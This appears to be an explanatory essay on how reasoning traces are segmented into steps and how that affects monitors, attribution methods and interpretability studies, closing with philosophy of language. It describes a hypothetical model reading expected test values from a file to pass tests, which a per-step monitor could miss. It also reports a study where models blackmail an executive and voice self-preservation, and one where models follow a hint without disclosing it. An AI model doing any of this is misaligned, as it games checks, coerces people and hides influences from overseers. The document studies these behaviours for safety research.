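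The 91.5% measures how often the parser agrees with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation, and there is no answer key for step boundaries to check either one against. The two segmentations also aren't independent, because Banfi and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, along with human inspection, to choose the phrases at which the parser cuts. If GPT-5 Mini tends to cut at "However" whether or not the reasoning changes there, the parser will probably do so as well, and their agreement will look like accuracy.

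Human judgements can depend on a model's in the same way. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.811 between expert labels and those of their automatic labeller (0.594 when every category counts equally, since agreement on rare ones was lower). But to save time, the experts started from the automatic labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. People who start from suggested labels tend to keep some that they would not have chosen themselves.

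Banfi and colleagues also tried cutting by meaning, using sentence embeddings and several algorithms. The groupings often followed sentence length and stock phrases more than the content of the reasoning, and no algorithm gave boundaries stable enough to use. The researchers call segmentation "underdetermined" because adjacent sentences may be separate steps, parts of one calculation or just connecting text.

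They didn't repeat their main analyses with the GPT-5 Mini boundaries, so the comparison doesn't show how much the findings depend on the parser. Some findings clearly depend on it to a degree. For example, they report that loops in which the model rechecks earlier work begin to appear once a trace reaches 35 to 45 steps. Each of those steps is at least about 100 characters long, so a method that cut more finely would give a higher number for the same traces.

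### One result under three cuts

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) provide the most informative check, in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, because they recomputed their result using other ways of cutting the traces into steps. The hypothesis, which comes from linguistics, is that people spread information evenly through what they say to avoid overloading the listener. Gwak and colleagues asked whether good reasoning traces also spread information evenly.

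They measured each step by its average entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest. They then rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1 within each trace and computed a global and a local measure. The global measure is the variance of the values over the whole trace. The local measure counts sudden jumps, which are changes between neighbouring steps more than three standard deviations from the average change.

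For each problem, they sampled five traces, picked one by its score, and measured how often the chosen trace had the right answer. When they cut the traces at blank lines, they concluded that good traces are smooth locally but uneven globally. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps gave higher accuracy than choosing the one with the most, and selecting for high variance usually worked better than selecting for low variance.

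They then repeated the test with the text cut into windows of 2,048 tokens regardless of content, and again with cuts at phrases such as "But" and "Wait". Testing three models on three mathematics contests gave nine comparisons for each kind of cut. The table shows how many went the expected way.

| Where the trace is cut | Fewer jumps gives higher accuracy | Higher variance gives higher accuracy |
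|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9 (all ties) | 8 of 9 |
| Marker phrases | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 (2 ties, 3 reversals) |

Gwak and colleagues conclude that the core trends remain stable across the different cuts, but the counts are more mixed. With fixed windows, choosing the trace with the most jumps gave the same accuracy as choosing the one with the fewest in all nine comparisons. They count these ties as successes because they state the expected pattern as "at most as accurate", which allows ties.

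The ties probably have a simple mathematical cause. Among *n* numbers, none can lie more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from their average. A jump of more than three standard deviations therefore requires at least 11 changes, or 12 steps. At 2,048 tokens per step, a trace must be longer than about 22,500 tokens to contain a jump. Shorter traces all have a count of zero, so the measure can't distinguish between them. The fixed-window test therefore neither supports nor contradicts the local finding.

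The global finding is less secure when the chain of thought is cut at marker phrases instead of blank lines. The clearest reversal is for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2025 AIME. With cuts at blank lines, the high-variance choice was right 52% of the time and the low-variance choice 33%. With cuts at marker phrases, the high-variance choice was right 27% of the time and the low-variance choice 43%.

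Some of these differences are noise. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about 3 percentage points, and the gap in several of the nine comparisons is that small. The blank-line figures are averages over three runs, while the other two rows come from one run each. Chance is a less likely explanation for a reversal from 19 points one way to 16 points the other, but a single run isn't enough to rule it out.

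### Judges that cite numbered steps

Monitors also depend on where the steps are cut. In *Reasoning Jury*, by Wang and colleagues, each judge first reads the whole trace alone and lists the defects it finds. For each defect, it must give the numbers of the steps involved, an explanation, a severity and a quotation from the trace. A moderator then either merges the lists in one pass or runs a debate in which the judges defend or withdraw their claims. In a debate, the moderator sees only what the judges write, not the trace, so that it can't act as another judge.

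Wang and colleagues tested this on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems in which people had marked which steps were wrong. The measure was balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps that judges flag with the share of correct steps they don't flag. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, scored 82.3 after a debate, while the best single copy scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, scored 73.7 working alone, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. Running the full set cost $12.35 with the jury and $79.13 with Opus. On a second benchmark, DeltaBench, the jury's lead over Opus was smaller (61.5 against 58.4).

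A majority vote did much worse than a debate. It found only 38 to 63% of the wrong steps, because the judges rarely picked exactly the same ones. Boundary F1 has a similar problem. If two judges notice the same mistake but one cites step 14, where it first appears, and the other cites step 15, where it causes a problem, a vote on exact step numbers counts them as disagreeing. Cutting the chain into smaller steps makes such mismatches more likely. In a debate, the judges can recognise that they are describing the same mistake.

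Hard2Verify's solutions come already divided into about nine steps each. Wang and colleagues applied their own rule to raw traces from another model, cutting at blank lines after end punctuation, and got about 154 steps per trace. The accuracy figures come from the coarse steps, so they may not hold for the fine ones. Wang and colleagues also instruct judges to flag every later step that builds on an error, so one early mistake produces more flagged steps in a finely cut trace. The researchers warn that rates of defects per step depend on how finely the trace is cut.

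The step numbers alone were less useful than the numbers with an explanation. Wang and colleagues took 877 traces in which the jury had found a defect and had the model that wrote them try each problem again. The model got 71.2% right when it received only the numbers of the faulty steps, and 76.2% when it also received the description and severity of each defect.

### Labelling steps by what they do

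Other monitors label each step by its function. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 reasoning models respond to 1,128 harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to divide each trace into small chunks and give each chunk one of six labels. The labels include ones for guessing what the user wants, noting that a request breaks a rule, steering towards a safe alternative, and directly harmful content. In a typical safe trace, the model first works out the user's intent, then raises the legal or ethical problem, then turns to something harmless.

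Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 35 human annotators, who chose the same chunk label 89.43% of the time. They also report a kappa of 0.845 as evidence that GPT-4o's segmentation is comparable to expert consensus. An older segmenter based on the language model BERT missed subtler changes of intent.

The share of a trace's tokens in harmful chunks ranged from 1.85% for one Qwen3 model to 41.25% for the smallest DeepSeek model. Across the 19 models, it had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the risk of the final answers. This share counts tokens instead of chunks, so it doesn't change if GPT-4o splits a harmful chunk in two and gives both halves the same label. Researchers who report what share of a trace is self-checking could count tokens for the same reason.

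Another of their measures does depend on the number of chunks. "Trajectory coherence" compares the risk in a trace with the risk of the answer. Each chunk *t* out of *T* gets a risk score *s*ₜ, and the total is

*R* = Σ (*t*/*T*) × *s*ₜ,

which gives later chunks more weight. A formula then squeezes *R* into the range from 0 to 1 before the comparison. Since *R* is a sum and not an average, it grows with the number of chunks. Take a trace in which every chunk steers towards safety, with a score of −0.8. Cut into four chunks, it has *R* = −2.0. Cut into eight, the same text has *R* = −3.6. If the answer is completely safe, the coherence score falls from 0.94 to 0.84 without any change in what the model wrote.

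This matters because Gao and colleagues infer from the lower coherence of riskier traces that risk builds up suddenly near the end of a trace. They may be right, but the number of chunks could also explain part of the pattern. Plotting the share of harmful tokens against position in the trace would be safer.

TRACES, by Belkhiter and colleagues, also uses labels to decide when a model should stop writing. It splits the text at blank lines, tags each step by type, and stops the model when the tags reach a certain mix. That mix is measured as shares of steps, as in Chen and colleagues' study, so the stopping point would move if the model began to put each sentence of its derivations in a separate paragraph. The developer would then have to reset the threshold.

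### More steps, more false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks every step and has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a sound trace of *n* steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Chen and colleagues' 100 traces averaged about 112 paragraphs or 182 sentences. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a trace of average length is about 68% when the steps are paragraphs and about 84% when they are sentences, even though the text is the same. To keep that chance down to 5%, the monitor would need an error rate of about 0.046% per paragraph or 0.028% per sentence.

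The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and equally likely for steps of any length, and real monitors won't meet either assumption exactly. False alarms probably cluster, because a monitor that misreads one step is likely to misread the next. More traces then have no false alarms, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. The false alarm rate may also depend on the length of the step. If it is proportional to length, the rate for sentences falls from 1% to about 0.61% and the total stays at 68%. But shorter steps could also be harder to judge if they don't hold a complete thought.

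In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues ran a jury on 1,920 traces from a contest with known answers. The jury found a defect in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, or about a third. Some of those 505 no doubt contain real mistakes that didn't affect the result. But even if all of them were false alarms, an independent error rate of about 0.26% per step would be enough to produce that many in traces of 154 steps. A monitor can therefore be right about almost every step and still interrupt a large share of sound traces.

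### Errors that no single step contains

Cutting more finely also makes problems easier to miss if the monitor reads each step by itself. For example, the pencil solution might end with a mistake: "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96. 30 are sold. That leaves 56." The last number should be 66, but a monitor that read only "That leaves 56" could not detect the mistake, because the 96 and the 30 are in the earlier sentences.

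Omissions are harder still. Chen and colleagues show a trace in which the model correctly states two conditions for a solution in two separate steps, but then works through only the first. Every step that mentions the conditions is true, and the error is a missing step.

Banfi and colleagues' graphs give some evidence about which faults depend on several steps. They trained a small neural network to classify steps using only the connections between them. It correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps with a clear factual or computational error. Redundancy is a relation between steps, so it shows up in the connections, while a wrong computation is usually contained in one step. A monitor that reads the text of each step separately may detect a wrong computation, but it can't recognise a repetition without the earlier steps.

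Misconduct can be spread out in the same way. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and its trace includes the following three steps, with a lot of ordinary work in between:

- "The tests compare the output with the values in results.txt."
- "The program can read any file in this folder."
- "It will be simpler to load the values than to compute them."

Each of these three steps could appear in honest work, but together they describe a plan to copy the answers. A monitor that scores each step separately and then takes the highest or average score could miss the plan.

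Longer steps help only if the related statements are close together. A better remedy is to let the monitor read more than the step it is scoring. The standard process reward model scores each step using the problem and all the earlier steps as well. The judges in *Reasoning Jury* read the entire trace, use the step numbers only to report what they find, and can cite several steps for one defect. But this requires a finished trace. A monitor that runs while the model is writing has only the steps so far, so it can't yet tell whether the model has dropped a condition or will return to it later.

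## Do the steps in the text match units in the model's computation?

A language model runs the same kind of computation for every token, including full stops and blank lines, and has no special operation for producing a step. A sentence is therefore a unit of the model's reasoning only if it functions as one in the model's internal computation or behavior. To test this, researchers change or remove sentences and check how the answer changes, or look inside the model for parts that respond to particular sentences.

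### How much one sentence changes the answer

Bogdan and colleagues chose to divide traces into sentences, which are more coherent than single tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. Sentences also often match the steps that a language model identifies when it divides a trace. This makes them convenient to study, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote the trace reasons in sentences.

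The study used ten mathematics questions that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The model's answers to these questions vary between attempts, so a single sentence in its reasoning could change the answer.

An older way to measure a sentence's effect is to interrupt the model just before and just after it and demand an immediate answer each time. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations had the largest effect. But the method underestimates the effect of plans. If the model decides in sentence 5 to convert a number and finishes converting it in sentence 30, an answer demanded after sentence 5 will still be a guess, so the method misses the decision's contribution to the result.

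Their own measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish its reasoning. Let *A* be the final answer when the model continues from a trace that includes sentence *S*ᵢ, and *A*′ the final answer when it writes another sentence, *T*ᵢ, in that place. Then

importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*[*p*(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*A*)],

where *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ means that the replacement differs in meaning from the original. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

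*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)),

summed over the possible answers *a*. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

Take the first sentence of the pencil solution, "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96." Suppose that of 100 continuations that keep it, 95 end in 66 and 5 in 56. Of 100 that replace it, 60 begin with a mere rewording, and 57 of those end in 66. The other 40 begin with something different, such as a guess at the total, and only 32 of them end in 66. All the rest end in 56. If we count all 100 replacements, the answer is 66 in 89% of cases and the divergence is about 0.03. If we count only the 40 that differ in meaning, the answer is 66 in 80% of cases and the divergence is

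0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.14.

The rewordings had hidden most of the effect. The estimate becomes unreliable when few replacements, say fewer than ten, have a different meaning. The measure also gives the size of a shift but not its direction, so a sentence that ruins a solution can score as high as one that saves it.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they made up more than half of all sentences. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, probably because the plan largely determines much of the arithmetic.

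One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Its chance of ending with the right answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model considers converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately does not reveal this rise, because it hasn't converted anything yet.

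Sentence 13 opens with "Alternatively", proposes converting the number to decimal, and then says what to do with the result. Any of those parts might have been enough to change the outcome. Bogdan and colleagues resample from the start of the sentence, so they can only attribute the effect to the sentence as a whole. Two of the replacements they list also led to the right answer. One was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", and the other proposed converting it "step by step" without mentioning decimal. "Let me think about the conversion process" led to a wrong answer. These are single continuations, so they can't show which words changed the outcome.

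### Where the model's attention goes

Measuring how sentences affect the answer doesn't show whether any part of the model processes sentences as units. In a transformer, attention heads assign weights that control how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier token. For each pair of sentences, Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over all pairs of tokens between them to measure how strongly the later sentence draws on the earlier one. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate attention from much of the later text on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks.

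The pattern is fairly stable. Heads that were selective on half of the problems tended to be selective on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), and the 16 most selective heads mostly focused on the same sentences (0.60, against 0.45 for randomly chosen heads). When Bogdan and colleagues switched off the 512 most selective of the model's 1,920 heads, its accuracy fell from 64% to 28%. It fell to 37% when they instead switched off 512 other heads, taken as far as possible from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the difference was small (49% against 53%). Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, though the difference was clear only with over a quarter of all heads off.

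These results support the view that some passages act as reference points for the rest of the trace. They are weaker evidence that those passages are sentences, because the averaging already treats sentences as the units. A head that attended only to the word "Alternatively" would appear to focus on the whole sentence containing it. The focus would also appear stronger in a shorter sentence, since a weight of 0.5 on one token averages 0.1 over five tokens and 0.02 over 25.

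In the base-16 trace, the attention patterns also suggest units larger than a sentence. The sentences that receive the most attention tend to begin or end a longer stretch of work. The model takes seven sentences to prepare a conversion formula, fourteen to evaluate it and eight to work out the number of binary digits. Bogdan and colleagues derived this division from the attention patterns in this one trace, so it illustrates the idea of larger units but doesn't test it.

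Attention weights alone don't show what causes what. To get closer to causes, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's probabilities for later tokens changed. In the base-16 trace, blocking the sentence where the model first doubts its answer of 20 markedly changed the probabilities for two later sentences, the one that gives the conflicting result of 19 and the one that suggests why the two results differ.

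Across the 20 traces, the results correlated weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), and somewhat more strongly for sentences fewer than five apart (0.34). Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, also carry information about a sentence's function. A simple classifier trained on last-layer activations distinguished eight kinds of sentence fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.71. It may have relied partly on vocabulary, because a word like "Wait" is almost enough to identify a sentence that expresses doubt. Bogdan and colleagues again averaged the activations over each sentence before training the classifier, so its success doesn't show that the model itself groups those tokens together.

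### Content that comes back

A solution can need a sentence's content even if removing the sentence doesn't change the answer, because the model may supply the content later. Suppose we replace the first sentence of the pencil solution with "First find how many pencils there were." The model will probably write "That is 96" next and still answer 66. The original sentence then scores close to zero, although the solution needed the 96.

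Macar and colleagues measure how hard it is to get rid of a sentence's content, which they call resilience. They resample the text from the sentence onwards and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they resample again from there. The number of rounds before nothing similar turns up is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate a stricter importance from only those continuations in which the content never returns:

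importance⁺⁺(*S*ᵢ) = *D*[*p*(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*)].

They tried this on a scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe it. Each of four reasoning models wrote 20 traces that ended in blackmail. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary measure, but sentences that formed a plan looked more important than the rest under the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), and their content disappeared after one to four rounds.

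Someone who read only one of these traces might well take the survival statement for the motive, so Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough. They reason that it is one draw from a distribution and can't show whether the model would have reached the same decision by another route. They don't claim to have shown that the models lack a drive for self-preservation, since the text may not reflect everything inside the model.

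The stricter measure also has a weakness. Continuations in which the 96 never appears are unusual, and in some of them the model will have misread the question or stopped early. Those would go wrong anyway, so part of the score reflects other problems that tend to occur when the 96 is missing.

The measure also changes what counts as a unit, because it assigns importance to a piece of content, wherever it appears and however many sentences express it, rather than to a particular stretch of text. Macar and colleagues take this further in a study of how a small Qwen model decides whether to interview a job candidate. For each CV, they grouped similar sentences from many traces into 32 clusters and measured how the chance of an interview changed when the model wrote a sentence from each cluster. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among those that lowered the chance most. "Therefore,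 the answer is no" appeared with a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

Some influences on a model's answer are spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions, they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of that trace, then from the first two, and so on. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A monitor could not identify a single step where the hint took effect, because the hint influenced many small choices,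 including choices not to reconsider.

### Single tokens where outcomes diverge

Other evidence points to a unit smaller than a sentence. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-3.5 responses one token at a time. At each position, they tried every alternative token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to very different outcomes.

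In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth. At first, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct one. Then the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and nearly all the probability shifted to that wrong answer. The effect of a single word was more surprising in an arithmetic problem, where the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by", although the bracket only added information that the solution didn't need.

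Such forks are common but far from universal. The share of responses with at least one clear change point ranged from 0% on a coin-flipping task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. On four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, the share was between 27% and 43%.

Unlikely alternative tokens can add up to a large chance of a different outcome. If each of 150 tokens had a 1% chance of diverting the outcome, only 22% of responses would reach the end without a diversion. Bigelow and colleagues estimate this survival rate from the probabilities of the alternative tokens, and their averages for the seven tasks range from 13% to 33%.

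GPT-3.5 is an old model that wrote short solutions, so these figures may not hold for today's reasoning models. In a long trace, a later self-check can undo the effect of an unlucky token, as when the model in the base-16 problem recovered from its answer of 20.

Forking tokens are compatible with important sentences because a single token can decide a whole statement or plan. If researchers resample only from the starts of sentences, they count a fork anywhere in a sentence towards the whole sentence's importance. In "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so there are 96", nearly all the risk of error is in the last number, but "96" affects the answer only because the rest of the sentence makes it the number of pencils.

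Bigelow and colleagues suspect that the token may not reflect any plan. They argue that someone telling a story who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" would be unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a model might. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the same forks would appear if the model had two plans and the token selected one of them.

### Steps merged to save computation

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method in which the user chooses the size of a unit. AttriCoT measures how much each unit in one finished trace depends on each earlier unit. It removes a unit, runs the remaining text through the model and records how much less probable each later unit becomes.

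In full, the method fits a linear model to these measurements. When it removes only one unit at a time, the fitted score for the effect of unit *i* on a later unit *t* is just a difference:

score(*i* → *t*) = *L*ₜ(with *i*) − *L*ₜ(without *i*),

where *L*ₜ is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit *t*. If "That leaves 66" has an average of −0.2 with the first sentence in place and −1.1 without it, the first sentence scores 0.9. The model only has to read the altered text and doesn't write any continuations, so the method is much cheaper than resampling.

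Wei and colleagues cut traces at blank lines, but if a trace has more than 100 steps, they merge neighbouring ones until 100 remain. A trace with 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs. A program picks which steps to merge so that the lengths stay fairly even, without regard to the reasoning. They set the limit because the number of runs needed to test the scores grows roughly with the square of the number of units. Belkhiter and colleagues counted an average of 469 steps on AIME problems, and in a trace of that length each merged unit would contain four or five of the original steps.

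To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of those before a given point, and measured how much less probable the next unit became. On grade-school problems, AttriCoT did 3 to 19% better than the stronger of two versions of a masking method from Bogdan and colleagues. AttriCoT should have some advantage in this test, which measures the same quantity it calculates. It also did better in nearly every comparison on harder problems, which probably required more merging. Both methods used the same units, so the results don't show whether a different division would have been better. But a method can evidently give useful scores to passages that nobody claims are natural steps.

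### What an intervention changes

Tests that edit a trace also alter the process they are meant to measure. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail traces. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. These insertions had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled the model at that point and it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and for some target meanings this eliminated blackmail altogether.

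One possible reason is that the model continued as if a handwritten sentence weren't there in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences it had produced by resampling. A small effect from an inserted sentence may therefore show only that the sentence didn't fit the surrounding text, not that the thought it expresses is unimportant.

Deleting a sentence can cause a similar problem, since it may leave a trace that the model would never have written. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention to the sentence can cause this problem too. The model may then have to fill a gap that wasn't in the original, so the measured effect mixes the loss of the sentence with the model's response to the gap.

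Resampling avoids most of this because the model writes all the text itself. But resampling shows what the model tends to do from a given point, not how it produced the particular trace being studied. Wei and colleagues give this as their reason for working with a single trace. They also leave out the mechanisms by which the model's internal representation of one thought affects a later one, and a real unit of computation would have to be found in those mechanisms.

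### Do the edges matter?

If deleting a sentence changes the answer, and the deletion itself didn't cause the change by disrupting the text, then the sentence contained something that mattered. But that something may not start and end where the sentence does. The pencil solution could also be cut into "12 boxes hold 8 pencils", "each, so there are 96. 30 are" and "sold. That leaves 66." The middle piece contains both numbers in the subtraction, so deleting it would probably make "66" much less likely, but few people would call it a step.

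Bogdan and colleagues' study doesn't include a control that compares real sentences with equally long spans that start and end at arbitrary points. The simplest such control would keep the sentence lengths, move every boundary along by about half a sentence, and repeat the measurement. Suppose all sentences have 20 tokens, and deleting one of them has an effect of 0.4 while deleting either of its neighbours has none. The table shows what a shift of ten tokens would do.

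| What carries the effect | Spans that match sentences | Spans shifted by ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token in the sentence | 0.4 in one span | 0.4 in one span |
| All its tokens, in equal shares | 0.4 in one span | 0.2 in each of two spans |
| The sentence as a whole, so that losing half is as bad as losing all | 0.4 in one span | 0.4 in each of two spans |

Deleting whole sentences gives only the middle column, which is the same in every row. Results like those in the last row would be the best evidence that the model treats the sentence as a unit. If most sentences behaved like the first row, cutting by sentence would be a convenient way to group effects that come from single tokens.

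This control would be hard to run by deletion, because removing half a sentence leaves broken text, and the model may react to the damage. Even when Wei and colleagues removed whole units, line breaks next to the gap sometimes merged with adjacent characters to form different tokens.

Resampling would be fairer, since a model can continue from the middle of a sentence as easily as from the end of one. The comparison would still have to control for the number of plausible continuations, which is usually larger at the start of a sentence and could by itself make sentence starts look special.

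Researchers could also check whether forking tokens tend to fall at the start of sentences. Sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces are about 29 tokens long, so if forks had no connection with sentences, about one in 29 would fall on a sentence's first token. A much higher share, when comparing only positions where the model was equally uncertain, would suggest that the start of a sentence is a real decision point.

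Another way to test whether neighbouring pieces belong to one unit would be to remove them together. If deleting both does no more harm than deleting either one alone, they probably belong to the same unit. One version of AttriCoT removes random pairs of units as well as single ones, but on average only about two of the pairs in each trace would be neighbours. Its linear model also assumes that the effects of two units add up, so it couldn't represent a case where deleting both does no more harm than deleting one.

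In the closest comparison so far, AdaptiveStep found that reward models did about as well at random positions as at drops in confidence. This is slight evidence against the idea that exact boundaries matter, but it concerns how well a separate model grades a solution, and a grader may not need to stop where the reasoning itself divides.

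## Can thoughts be told apart only by the words that express them?

Wording A of the pencil solution contains the clause "12 boxes hold 8 pencils each", and wording C contains "8 were held by each of 12 boxes". Most people would call this one thought in two forms. Some philosophers have tied thought so closely to language that they seem to rule this out, because nothing except the words could then make it one thought or two. Their arguments concern three claims that are easy to confuse:

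- **(a)** We can specify a thought only by giving a sentence.
- **(b)** Only a creature with a language can have thoughts.
- **(c)** A thought is an occurrence of a sentence, so a different sentence is a different thought.

Philosophers usually call an occurrence of a sentence a "token", which has nothing to do with the word-pieces that a language model writes.

Only (c) makes a thought depend on its exact wording. Claim (a) allows thoughts to be like temperatures, which we can state only by giving a number on some scale, even though 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. Claim (b) also allows rewording. Only people with a language can tell jokes, but they can tell the same joke in different words. Claim (c) implies (b), because a creature without a language has no sentences to think with, but the converse doesn't hold.

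The word "thought" is itself ambiguous. Preston, in his *Introduction* to a collection of papers on thought and language, describes how the German logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of thinking from the performance of it. If Ann and Ben both think that 66 pencils are left, there are two performances but only one content. Ann's performance might involve one sentence and Ben's another without any difference in what they think. So anyone who argues from sentences to thoughts has to say whether they are counting performances or contents. (Whether the performances are separate events is another matter.)

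### Davidson on what a dog can think

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known arguments for (b). In *Thought and talk* (1975), he starts from the fact that speaking depends on thinking. To count as speaking, someone who utters "The candle is out" in English must intend to say something that is true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these sounds will say it. He then argues that thinking also depends on speech.

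One of his arguments uses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat up a tree. If the tree is a maple, we could report that the dog thinks the cat went up the tree or that it thinks the cat went up the maple, and the dog's barking at the trunk fits both reports.

With people, the choice between such reports can matter. Suppose the dog's master is the president of the local bank. A customer may believe that the president of the bank is at home without believing that the dog's master is at home, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. Replacing one description with the other turns a true report of her belief into a false one. We can find out which report is right by talking to her, but nothing the dog does would favour one over the other. The argument is then:

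1. Thoughts have definite content.
2. Things expressed in language have definite content.
3. So only creatures with a language have thoughts.

The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because it needs the premise that only language has definite content, and Davidson doesn't argue for that premise. She gives the same answer to the argument from substitution, since language may not be the only thing with this feature. It is also unclear whether all our own beliefs have definite content. And even if thought had to be linguistic, the language could be an internal code of the kind Jerry Fodor proposed, which a dog might have without understanding any English.

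The two descriptions in the bank example differ in meaning as well as wording, which is why the customer can believe one without the other. Changing the words did change the truth of the report, but this doesn't support (c), because the example doesn't show what happens when the wording changes and the meaning stays the same.

Davidson did not think that these considerations were enough, and his main argument is different:

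1. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief must have a language.
3. So only creatures with a language have beliefs, or any of the other thoughts that depend on beliefs.

To support the first premise, Davidson holds that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. His essay "Rational Animals" uses surprise as an example. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised only if he notices the contrast between what he believed and what he now sees. To support the second premise, Davidson says that the idea of a false belief belongs to the interpretation of speech, where we sometimes make sense of what people say by supposing that they are wrong.

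The support given for the second premise seems to support its converse instead. If interpreting speech requires the idea of a false belief, then every interpreter has that idea, but creatures that don't interpret anyone's speech might have it too.

Roskies objects that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. She argues that evidence from child and animal psychology makes the argument unsound on each meaning. The premises can all be true only if the meaning changes between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, if having the concept means being able to say what someone with a false belief will do, most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of it, although they talk and clearly have beliefs, which counts against the first premise. If having the concept means only noticing when things aren't as expected, babies and many animals seem to have it, which counts against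 the second.

Davidson also argued that a creature that had always lived alone couldn't think, because it would need interaction with another creature to settle what its thoughts were about, and communication in language to acquire the idea of objective truth. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy replies that these reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to interact in these ways, not that it must already have done so.

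Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow. The course notes *Donald Davidson* suggest reading Davidson's "Rational Animals" as a defence of that remark. The remark is about which thoughts a dog can have. Neither it nor Davidson's arguments imply that a person who expects something tomorrow must put it in one particular sentence. Davidson later compared the sentences we use to report beliefs with the numbers we use to report weights, and the same weight has one number in pounds and another in kilograms.

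### Explaining thought through language

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher and interpreter of Frege, claimed that we have to explain what thoughts are by explaining what sentences mean. His case has roughly four premises:

1. Thoughts are objective. Two people can have the same thought and disagree about whether it is true, so it can't be a private item in one person's mind.
2. Frege explained this by placing thoughts in a realm of their own, outside both minds and the physical world, which is mythology.
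3. A public language makes thoughts objective without the mythology, because its speakers share the meanings of its sentences.
4. Language can express every thought.

Critics have attacked the last premise using an idea from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who described how perception can "fulfil" a thought. Suppose someone thinks that the pencil on the desk is blunt, then looks and sees that it is. What they see confirms the thought but is more specific, because the point is worn down at one particular angle and "blunt" also describes points worn down in other ways. If that extra detail is part of what the person thinks, then some of what they think goes beyond the words. Dummett's supporters could answer that the detail belongs to seeing and not to thinking, or that the person could point and say "blunt like that". So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a thought.

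Another reply is that turning to language is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep thoughts objective. It isn't sufficient because a philosopher can treat the meanings of words as private mental items too.

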